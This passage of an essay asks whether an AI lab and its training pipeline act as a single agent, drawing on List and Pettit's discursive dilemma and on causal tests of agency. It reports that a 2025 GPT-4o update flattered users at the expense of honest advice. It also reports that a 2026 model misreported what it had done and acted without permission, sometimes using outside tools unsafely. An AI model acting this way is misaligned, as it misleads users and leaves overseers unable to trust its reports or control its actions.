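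In both cases, further training could have lowered the loss or raised the reward, but the lab chose not to continue. Neither decision would make sense if continued training were the highest goal. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), writes on the company's behalf that if certain safety bars can't be met without slowing the growth of capabilities, the safety bars should take priority.

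A ranking of this kind can be strict or a matter of degree. Under a strict ranking, the lab trains only if its safeguards meet the required level, however much it loses by waiting. If it weighs its goals against each other, it trains whenever the expected benefit of going ahead is greater than the expected harm. Both policies can produce a six-week delay, but they can lead to different decisions when the lab stands to lose more by waiting, for instance because a competitor is about to take the lead. A lab with a strict ranking would keep waiting, while one that weighs its goals might resume training with the same safeguards it had considered inadequate a month earlier.

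Amodei's statements fit a weighing of goals better than a strict ranking, at least on the question of stopping altogether. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei would extend the delay if necessary but regards halting AI progress as infeasible and undesirable. When OpenAI was moving work to more secure computing environments in August, it moved safety and alignment research first. The order in which a lab restarts its work may be better evidence of how it ranks its goals than a public statement, because the lab gives something up by making other projects wait.

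These decisions might still reflect only the goals of a few executives. Amodei describes Anthropic's new standard and the delay together, so an outsider cannot tell whether an existing rule required the company to stop or its leaders decided to stop and raised the standard to match. A different chief executive might not have raised the standard, and then there would have been no shortfall to correct. OpenAI's August pause is better evidence of a goal that belongs to the organisation because a published threshold already existed, although OpenAI's leaders could have rejected the advice to act on it.

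The leaders may also have had other reasons. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a possible joint pause with rival labs after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Anthropic's announcement came less than two weeks after its shares began trading. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways that are hard to see. If a lab had little to lose from a pause because it was short of computing capacity, the pause would be weak evidence of how it ranks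 safety against progress.

The labs' next steps could help separate these explanations. As an experiment, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. During its September pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Suppose a year from now an engineer holds up a run because the documentation is incomplete, the researchers fix it, and no executive hears about the delay until afterwards. The lab would then be pursuing the goal through its own procedures, even if the goal began as one person's intention.

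## Testing whether its judgments hold together

A lab can track its models accurately and correct course when they fall short, yet still hold judgments that contradict one another. Too many contradictions would count against calling a lab and its pipeline an agent. The discursive dilemma is one way they can arise.

In an invented example, three reviewers, Ruth, Omar and Jin, must decide whether a model is safe enough (P), whether it is useful enough (Q) and whether to release it (R). All three accept the rule that they should release it if and only if it is both safe enough and useful enough.

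| | P: safe enough? | Q: useful enough? | R: release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Omar | yes | no | no |
| Jin | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer follows the rule, but the majority answers break it, because the group finds the model safe and useful but refuses to release it. Ruth and Omar judge it safe, Ruth and Jin judge it useful, and only Ruth judges it both.

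*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) credits legal scholars with noticing the problem in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. If three judges' answers followed the same pattern as the reviewers', the court would find by majority vote that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable.

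In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee votes against a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, although all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If a lab required a model to be affordable as well as safe and useful, a majority of reviewers could likewise accept each condition even though every reviewer opposed the release.

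The votes can take place at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A lab could similarly promise a model by the summer, later require outside testing before every release, and then assign all its testing budget to another project until autumn. Each decision might have majority support, but the lab could not carry out all three.

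### Why a better voting rule does not help

Majority voting is only one way to combine people's answers, so one might look for a better one. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can succeed if it meets three conditions, each of which sounds reasonable:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of answers, provided that each member's own answers are rational.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap answers, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
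- Systematicity: the group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

List and Pettit call answers "rational" if they are complete, consistent and deductively closed, and they require this of the group's answers as well as each member's. The group's answers are complete if it accepts either each proposition at issue or its negation, and consistent if it never accepts both. They are deductively closed if the group accepts whatever follows logically from what it already accepts. The theorem is that no procedure satisfies all these requirements for a group of two or more people who have to judge at least P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q".

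Under anonymity, only the number of people who accept a proposition can matter, not who they are. Under systematicity, any two propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same answer. In the invented case, P and Q have two supporters each, and so does "not both P and Q", which Omar and Jin accept. The procedure must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", so the group would have to accept P after all.

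The same argument works for larger groups. Adding a pair of reviewers, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, gives each of the three propositions one more supporter, so their support stays equal. In a group with an even number of members, an even split on "P and Q" is enough, because it then has as many supporters as its negation and the procedure must accept both or neither. The argument does not depend on a threshold, so requiring two thirds of the votes instead of half would not avoid the problem.

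The theorem guarantees that such a procedure fails for some pattern of answers, but it may not fail often. Majority voting gives consistent answers for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The majority's answers then always match those of the person in the middle, which are consistent. The three reviewers can't form such a line, because whoever stands in the middle disagrees with both neighbours about something: Ruth about release, Omar about usefulness or Jin about safety. A lab's staff could probably form one if they differ only in how cautious they are, but might not if some worry about safety and others about usefulness.

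### Ways out

A group can be sure of avoiding contradictions only if it gives up one of the requirements. What happens to the invented model depends on which requirement the group gives up.

| Procedure | Verdict on the invented model | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on safety and usefulness; the rule then settles release | Safe, useful, release | Systematicity |
| One appointed person, say Omar, answers every question | Safe, not useful, don't release | Anonymity |
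| Omar decides on safety and Jin on usefulness | Safe, useful, release | Anonymity and systematicity |
| Unanimity on every question | No view on any of them | Completeness |
| Straw vote, then revision | Depends on which answer the group revises | Systematicity |

If the reviewers vote only on the premises, they release the model even though two of the three oppose releasing it. The group can still defend that decision, because it follows from judgments the group has made. If they vote only on release, they hold the model back, even though most of them think it is safe and most think it is useful. Like the philosophy department that voted for a language requirement, they then have no agreed reason for their decision.

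List and Pettit treat voting on the premises as one form of a broader strategy, in which a group gives some questions priority and lets their answers settle the rest. The priority questions have to be logically independent, since otherwise they could produce a dilemma among themselves. The members also have to agree on which questions come first, and they may not. For example, a reviewer who has spent a week with the model and is sure it shouldn't be released may reason backwards and conclude that it must be unsafe, whatever the tests indicated.

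Letting experts decide separate questions is probably closest to how labs work, but it can produce a decision that none of the experts would make alone. In the table, neither Omar nor Jin would release the model, but the lab releases it because Omar finds it safe and Jin finds it useful enough. If they exchanged jobs, Jin would find the model unsafe, Omar would find it not useful enough, and the lab would hold it back. This dependence on who has which job makes sense only if each expert knows more than the other about their assigned question.

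Requiring unanimity keeps a group's judgments consistent but often prevents it from reaching any. A somewhat lower threshold also ensures consistency. If there are k questions, the group can accept only answers that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. With three questions and 12 reviewers, that means at least nine votes. At most three reviewers then reject each accepted answer, so at least three reviewers accept all of them. Since those reviewers are each consistent, the accepted answers are too. But List and Pettit warn that in most situations a group that could decide only when its members largely agreed would get nothing done.

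In the straw vote, which List and Pettit discuss in *Group Agency*, the members vote provisionally, look at the results together and, if they find a contradiction, decide which answer to give up. They might conclude that the model is less safe than most of them had thought, or that they should release it after all. Somebody has to notice the contradiction, and the group has to treat it as a reason to think again, as a rational person does on discovering two incompatible beliefs. A group that revises its answers in this way therefore gives better evidence of agency than one whose voting rule happens to keep its answers consistent.

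A group can also tolerate the contradiction, or accept P and Q without drawing the conclusion that follows. List and Pettit reject both options because such irrational judgments could hardly guide action. A lab could end up with such judgments without anyone choosing to tolerate them, for instance if the people who accept P never meet the people who accept Q.

### How the group's view depends on its members

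The dilemma also affects what it means for a belief to belong to a group, because a group's view on whether to release a model can change even when no member's view on releasing it does. Suppose the reviewers use the premise vote, and Omar changes his mind about both conditions, so that he now agrees with Jin that the model is useful but unsafe. Ruth is still in favour of release, and the other two are still against it. But a majority now thinks the model is unsafe, so the group holds it back, whereas before it would have released it.

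So knowing only the three reviewers' views on release would not be enough to tell which decision the group had made. Philosophers say that a group's judgments supervene on its members' judgments if the group's judgments could not differ without some difference in the members'. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that a rational group's judgment on a question cannot generally supervene on the members' judgments on that question alone. The group's judgments still come entirely from its members, but they have to supervene on the members' whole sets of judgments, which is why List and Pettit call the relation "setwise" or holistic.

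Voting on premises can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects, so asking a lab's researchers one by one whether they believe a model is ready would be a poor way to find out what the lab believes. This possibility also rebuts the simplest form of the view that a group's belief is only shorthand for what most members believe.

The step from there to a separate agent is much more doubtful. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's core argument is invalid. They note that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its beliefs on one question often depend on members' attitudes to others. They infer that one cannot readily reduce facts about the group to facts about its members, or predict the group's beliefs from theirs. The invented case supports the objection. The group's decision takes longer to calculate because it depends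 on the reviewers' answers about safety and usefulness, but someone who knows those six answers and the voting rule can still calculate it exactly.

*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006) questions whether groups need setwise supervenience at all. On this view, systematic feedback between a group's rationality and how some of its members are disposed to behave is probably enough to remove the mystery about group agency. This fits a lab quite well, since researchers read what the lab decided last time and adjust their own proposals to it. That may keep the lab's judgments consistent even if no fixed function turns the researchers' opinions into the lab's. Members may also adjust in less helpful ways. Omar could block the release by calling the model unsafe when he thinks it is safe, and critics use such strategic voting as an argument against group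 agents.

### Separate tests, teams and release gates

Labs seldom decide on a release by counting votes. More often a model must pass a series of gates, each with its own test and team. List and Pettit did not write about such arrangements, and their theorem doesn't apply directly where nobody combines several people's answers to the same questions. But separate gates can leave a lab with the same sort of contradiction.

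Suppose a lab requires that a model give harmful answers to no more than 2% of dangerous requests and refuse no more than 5% of legitimate ones. The safety team tests the model with a filter that blocks suspicious requests, and finds that it gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests. The product team tests it without the filter, because the filter slows down the tests, and finds that it refuses 3% of legitimate requests. Both teams record a pass. However, the model refuses 20% of legitimate requests with the filter on, and gives harmful answers to 6% of dangerous ones with it off. The lab has therefore recorded that the model is both safe and useful, although it fails one of the two requirements whether the filter is on or off.

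Everyone in this example applied the rules correctly and reported a true result. The error comes from treating results about two configurations as if they were about one. Testing different checkpoints, or changing the model between gates, could cause the same error. The lab would find the problem if both teams tested the exact version it intends to release and somebody compared the results.

A hierarchy is another way to avoid inconsistency. If one senior person reads all the reports and decides, the final judgments will be about as consistent as that person's own. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly rely on something like this, by giving directors the authority to keep the organisation from contradicting itself. That authority can be limited, for example by letting a director step in only when two gates conflict, or by giving staff a right of appeal.

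The lab's unity then depends on one person's judgment, which raises Pettit's doubt about groups run by a single powerful individual. A hierarchy in which successive directors use the same records and must answer the same objections is better evidence of a group agent.

Even if a director's decisions are consistent with each other, the pipeline may not be consistent with them. A reward is also a kind of stored judgment about which behaviour is better, and the optimizer keeps applying it until somebody changes it. For example, a director may decide that honesty matters more than pleasing users while the reward still gives higher scores to answers that please them.

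### How OpenAI released a flattering model

Something close to this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May.

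The problem began in training, where OpenAI uses several reward signals at once for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

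OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights of these signals, but made-up numbers show how such a shift can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.94 to 0.72. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.80 to 0.70. Each signal gives the same scores in both cases, so testing each one separately would find nothing wrong.

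Before the launch, OpenAI had three main sources of evidence about how the new model behaved:

- Offline evaluations, in which staff run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users received the new model, seemed to indicate that those users liked it.
- Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, were less comfortable. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

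No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and were researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work had not become part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable measurements and the unease of some experienced testers. It launched the model because of positive signals from users who had tried it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout for whoever made the decision, which could mean a committee, a single manager or a procedure that nobody stopped.

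The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, because this was faster than replacing the model. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

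The two accounts explain the failure somewhat differently. In the first, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to steer the model away from flattery in training, to let more users test models before launch and to offer a choice of personalities. The second account added the interaction between rewards, the testers' warnings and the decision to overrule them. It also announced changes to the rules for release:

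- Hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and problems of personality can now formally block a launch.
- OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.
- The release process will include tests for sycophancy, and better tests of whether models follow the Model Spec.
- Some models will first go to volunteers, in an extra testing phase.
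- Announcements of even small updates will explain the known limitations.

### Disunity in April, correction in May

The disagreement between the A/B tests and the expert testers is weaker evidence of disunity than it may seem. In a discursive dilemma, a group accepts judgments that can't all be true. But OpenAI had conflicting evidence about one question, whether the model was fit to release. An individual can face the same conflict, as a doctor does when a patient looks unwell but has a normal blood test. Trusting the wrong evidence is a mistake, but a single agent can make it too.

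A more serious conflict was between the company's written standard and its training. The Model Spec, which the company used as a starting point for shaping its models' behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy. But the new combination of rewards made sycophancy more likely, and no release test checked the resulting model against the Spec. The people who wrote the rule, the optimizer that applied the rewards and the people who approved the launch were in effect working towards different models. It is therefore difficult to say what the lab-pipeline system as a whole wanted GPT-4o to be like during that period.

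OpenAI's next steps are easier to see as coming from one point of view. The company compared the model with its standard, reversed the decision it had made days earlier and then changed the procedure that had led to it. This resembles a straw vote followed by revision. In practice OpenAI had accepted that good scores and satisfied trial users were enough to justify an update of this kind. When that principle led to a release it could not defend, the company abandoned both the principle and the release. Restoring the old model alone would have left the next update open to the same mistake.

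Much of the pressure came from outside, though, and OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. The company could still be part of a single agent, since people also discover their own inconsistencies when others point them out. But it suggests that the lab and its pipeline could not yet detect this inconsistency on their own. And if the same executive approved the launch and ordered the rollback, the episode may show only that one person changed their mind and a large staff carried out the decision. The new rules are the part most likely to outlast any individual, but in May 2025 OpenAI had only promised them.

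### A release cancelled in 2026

A later decision gives some idea of whether OpenAI kept them. The company had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

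The model was reportedly less prone to laziness, but it had become worse in two other ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI did not let the improvement make up for these faults. In terms of the invented example, it accepted that a model must be both safe enough and useful enough, found that one condition failed, and concluded that the model fell short.

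OpenAI had promised to treat deception, among other behaviours, as grounds for blocking a launch. Before May 2025, by its own account, it had used tests for deception more to track general progress than to stop a release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the new rule almost 17 months after the company announced it, a consistency one would expect if the rule had become part of how the lab works.

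But neither Pearl nor CBS News attributes the decision to that rule, and OpenAI had other reasons for caution. News of the cancellation came during the September pause in training that followed a security incident. A lab under that much scrutiny might have held back a deceptive model regardless of its rules.

The case also does not test the most demanding promise. Saying that a model has regressed means comparing it with an earlier one, so OpenAI probably had measurements that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. In April 2025 the measurements were favourable and only the testers were uneasy. OpenAI would show that it now weighs testers' doubts differently if their distrust led it to stop the launch of a model that had scored well and pleased its trial users.

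## Testing by changing one thing and predicting the response

To find out whether OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its rule about deception or because of the scrutiny it was under, we would need to know what the company would have done with the rule but without the scrutiny. Researchers who study causes approach such questions by intervening, which means changing one thing, holding the rest fixed and observing the effect. The same method can test for agency.

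### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, and offers this as one way of making the intentional stance precise. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change it on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The firm is therefore an agent and the rock is not, even though the rock's size is as well suited to blocking the pipe as the firm's price is to making a profit.

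Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse lands on its chosen side only a quarter of the time.

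Another intervention can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Similarly, if a lab pursues a benchmark score only as a means to a useful model, it should stop adjusting its training to the score once it learns that the score is unrelated to usefulness.

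The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for example by learning over repeated trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has formed a habit, the mouse's failure to respond proves nothing. A training pipeline needs time for the same reason. The optimizer responds to a new reward within a run, but the slow loop can respond only after somebody has read the results.

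### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapt as a single system, and that system counts as an agent.

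Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Once training ends, a model's parameters are frozen, and in general it will behave as before even if its actions have new effects. The training process would have produced a different model in a different environment, so they count it as an agent but generally not the trained model. This conclusion fits the systems of 2022 better than current language models, which can often change their plans when told that a tool now works differently.

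Like the thermostat, an optimizer does not adapt when the effects of its own updates change. If a bug reversed the sign of every update, gradient descent would keep following its equation and the loss would rise until an engineer noticed and repaired the code. The fast loop of gradient descent and the slower loop of engineering, taken together, would therefore have adapted.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), a forum post by zac_kenton, summarises work co-authored with Tom Everitt and others. In the comments, Everitt says that a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. He contrasts it with "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned, though he describes his thoughts on these as half-developed. On this view, a lab and its pipeline could adapt as a whole simply because the people in it are proper agents. Counting the makers as part of the agent also leaves no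 obvious place to stop, since schools and evolution shaped the designers too. The test therefore needs some other way to set the boundary, such as requiring each part to play an active role in the present.

The method has particular trouble distinguishing agents that share a goal. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm assigns decisions to agents according to the goals those decisions serve. When they considered a robot that helps a person and shares the person's goal, the algorithm wrongly identified a single agent. They attribute the error to an assumption that doesn't hold in this case. The algorithm could make the same mistake with a research team and an optimizer that perfectly served the team's goal, so it can't be trusted to tell a group agent from two agents with a common goal.

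### Replacing several agents with one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) asks when a model with one agent can stand in for a model with several. It first defines what it means to respond rationally to a utility, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Something responds rationally if, in every context, it behaves in a way that some conception of rationality allows. A context is one way of setting how everything else in the model works. The paper mainly uses the conception called best response, which requires the behaviour with the highest expected utility given what everything else is doing.

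This definition is far too broad. If every outcome has the same utility, every behaviour is equally good, so even a rock responds rationally. Describing the rock as an agent then yields no false predictions, but only because it yields no real predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts.

That excludes the rock, but not a wooden door that sticks in wet climates. The door responds differently to the same push in wet and dry climates, and if all outcomes are equally good, whatever it does is optimal. A convincing claim of agency also needs a utility that makes some of the things the system might have done suboptimal.

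The next step is causal abstraction, which means replacing a detailed causal model with a simpler one that still gives the right answers about interventions. Suppose ten researchers each have a preferred length for a model's answers, and a simpler model replaces them with one team whose preference is their average. If one researcher's preference rises by 1, the team's should rise by 0.1. The simpler model is valid if the predicted answer length is the same whether one works it out from the ten researchers or from the team. In general, the condition is

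P(τ(V) after y) = P(V\* after ω(y))

V stands for the variables in the detailed model and V\* for those in the simpler one. P gives the probabilities of the outcomes. The intervention y acts on the detailed model, ω translates it into an intervention on the simpler model, and τ translates the detailed outcomes into the simpler model's outcomes. The abstraction is strong if every intervention on the simpler model also corresponds to a possible intervention on the detailed one. If a valid simpler model has a single non-trivial agent where the detailed model has several, one can treat them as a collective agent.

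Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out agency at the higher level. It applies when three conditions hold:

- The simpler model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The translation keeps different inputs to the supposed agent distinct.
- Each part of the supposed agent follows a fixed rule that does not depend on how the rest of the model works.

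In that case, the whole is not a non-trivial agent, because such an agent would have to respond differently to the same input in at least two contexts. Since the abstraction is strong, every context in the simpler model comes from some intervention on the details. The parts follow the same rules in any two of these contexts, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The translation doesn't mix up any inputs, so the whole also responds in the same way.

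If K2-Horizon's monitoring program, checkpoint-saving script and processor scheduler each follow a fixed rule, connecting them could not produce a non-trivial agent. The proposition no longer applies once the system includes engineers who rewrite the rules, but that doesn't prove the larger system is an agent.

The condition about inputs prevents the common mistake of reading a change in the inputs as a change in the system. Suppose a filter blocks requests about computer viruses and allows requests for recipes. If an observer records both as "requests", the filter will seem to get stricter whenever more people ask about viruses, although its rule hasn't changed.

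### A goal that neither part has

Actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, show how a whole can have a goal that its parts lack. The critic predicts the reward for each available action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic does best when its predictions are accurate, whether the reward is high or low. The actor responds only to the predictions.

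Suppose action A leads to a good state with probability 0.3 and action B does so with probability 0.8. The good state earns a reward with probability 0.9 and the bad state with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts

A: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
B: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

and the actor chooses B. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic revises its predictions and the actor chooses A. If the experimenter swaps the effects but holds the predictions fixed, the actor still chooses B. Neither part pursues the reward, but together they choose whichever action earns more of it.

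Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst who treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence the state. They suggested a coarser model with a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this model is a strong abstraction in which the agent maximises reward. So a lab can still be one agent even if its evaluators care only about accurate scores and its optimizer only follows the reward.

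The proof gives the critic accurate predictions about both actions, even though its score depends only on the action taken. A critic that wrongly predicted a poor result from A might never correct the error, because the actor would never try A. The K2 team was in a similar position because it never trained its instruction-heavy data mixture at full size.

Jørgensen and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which two agents have exactly the same goal but don't form a collective agent. Each chooses 0 or 1. They each receive 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. If they start at 0 and 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both choices would pick 1 and 1, so the one-agent model gives the wrong answer.

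Something similar could happen to a training team and an evaluation team that both want to adopt a new data format. If whichever team switches first will break the other's software, both could go months without switching. In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, the one-agent model becomes valid if each agent correctly anticipates how the other will respond. The teams could do this by agreeing on a date to switch. Evidence that a lab's staff share a goal is therefore weaker support for treating them as one agent than evidence that they have a way of acting on it together.

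### Countries that vote on pollution

Real groups rarely match a one-agent model exactly, so it helps to measure how close they come. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has a utility of the form

U = aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world's. The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. The interventions lower a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

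The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences should change the countries' preferences. They then tested the predictions on 500 new interventions and compared them with a baseline that assumed the interventions had no effect.

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
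|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences and the country maximises total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The first result is almost guaranteed. That method uses payments to make honest reports worthwhile, and utilities of this form add up to another of the same form, so the one-agent model is exactly right in theory. The median vote is a better test because its design did not ensure that a country would behave like a single agent.

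If a country is ruled by a randomly chosen dictator, its behaviour depends on who is chosen. A lab would be similar if each release depended on the personal views of whichever manager was on duty. Predictions about such a country may have a high error because it has no stable preferences, or because even someone who knew every citizen perfectly could not predict who would be chosen. The high error therefore doesn't measure disunity alone.

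### An invented pipeline

Neither group of researchers applied its test to an AI lab, but a small invented pipeline shows how the test could work. Suppose a team values each of its model's answers at 10x − x², where x is the answer's length in hundreds of words. This value is highest where its slope, 10 − 2x, is zero, so the best length is x = 5, or 500 words.

The reward comes from human raters who like long answers more than the team does. Their bias adds kx, so the reward is (10 + k)x − x² and the optimizer reaches a length of (10 + k)/2. If k is 4, the answers are 700 words long.

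From outside, this could be an agent that wants 500 words and misses, or one that wants 700 and succeeds. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone never shows how much of it is due to an agent's goal and how much to the more or less rational way the agent pursues that goal. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation. In the invented pipeline, though, an experimenter can change the raters and the team's valuation separately.

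Removing half the raters' bias reduces the length to 6, and removing all of it reduces the length to 5. The experimenter then restores the bias and changes the team's valuation to 6x − x², for which the best length is 3. If the new valuation feeds into the reward, the reward becomes (6 + 4)x − x² and the length is 5. The table compares these results with those expected under three possible goals.

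| Intervention | Actual length | Goal: the team's best length | Goal: always 7 | Goal: the team's best length plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Half the bias removed | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| All the bias removed | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Bias restored, team's valuation changed | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

If an experimenter changed only the team's valuation, so that the team's best length fell from 500 words to 300, the length of the answers would fall from 700 words to 500. The answers would be 200 words too long both times. One could read this constant offset as the system consistently pursuing a different goal, answers somewhat longer than the team's ideal, so the offset alone is not evidence against a single agent.

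The evidence against a single agent is that changing the raters shrinks the gap from 2 to 1 to 0. None of the three goals predicts all four results. The lengths are a compromise between what the team values and what the raters like, and they change when either changes.

Treating the whole system as a single agent can still give correct predictions in every case if the agent's goal can change too. The goal would be to maximise (10 + k)x − x², with 6 in place of 10 after the team changes its valuation. Jørgensen and colleagues allow something like this, since a country's preferences in their simulation change with its citizens'. But this goal is just the reward, which the optimizer was already maximising. Attributing it to the whole system means treating the raters' bias as part of the system's goal. If the team regards 700-word answers as a fault when it sees them, the bias looks more like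 an error.

To add the slow loop to the example, suppose the team measures the answers after each run and adds a penalty c for length, making the reward (10 + k − c)x − x². The team raises c by 2 for every 100 words the answers are too long and lowers it by 2 for every 100 words they are too short. The first run gives a length of 7, so the team sets c to 4, and the second run gives 5. If the experimenter now halves the bias, the next run gives 4, the team lowers c to 2, and the run after that gives 5 again. If the experimenter instead changes the valuation to 6x − x² while k and c are both 4, the next run gives 3, which is the new best length.

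When both loops are running, the team's valuation predicts where the length settles, whichever part the experimenter changes. A single agent would behave this way, but so would a few people who all wanted 500-word answers and had good software, so passing the test doesn't show whose goal it is.

OpenAI's release and correction of its flattering GPT-4o update followed a similar course, but OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from the episode how the system would have responded to each change alone.

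### How the choice of variables changes the answer

The result of the test also depends on which variables the observer includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. In a model with all three, the blueprint is a decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the model omits only the blueprint, the thermometer itself appears as the decision, and if it omits only whether the thermometer reads correctly, producing a certain kind of thermometer appears as the goal.

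In the invented pipeline, an observer who treats the raters as part of the environment and reward as the outcome will find that the optimizer is an agent that maximises reward in all four cases. An observer who includes the raters in the system and treats answer length as the outcome will find no single fixed goal until the team starts correcting. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second is about the lab-pipeline system.

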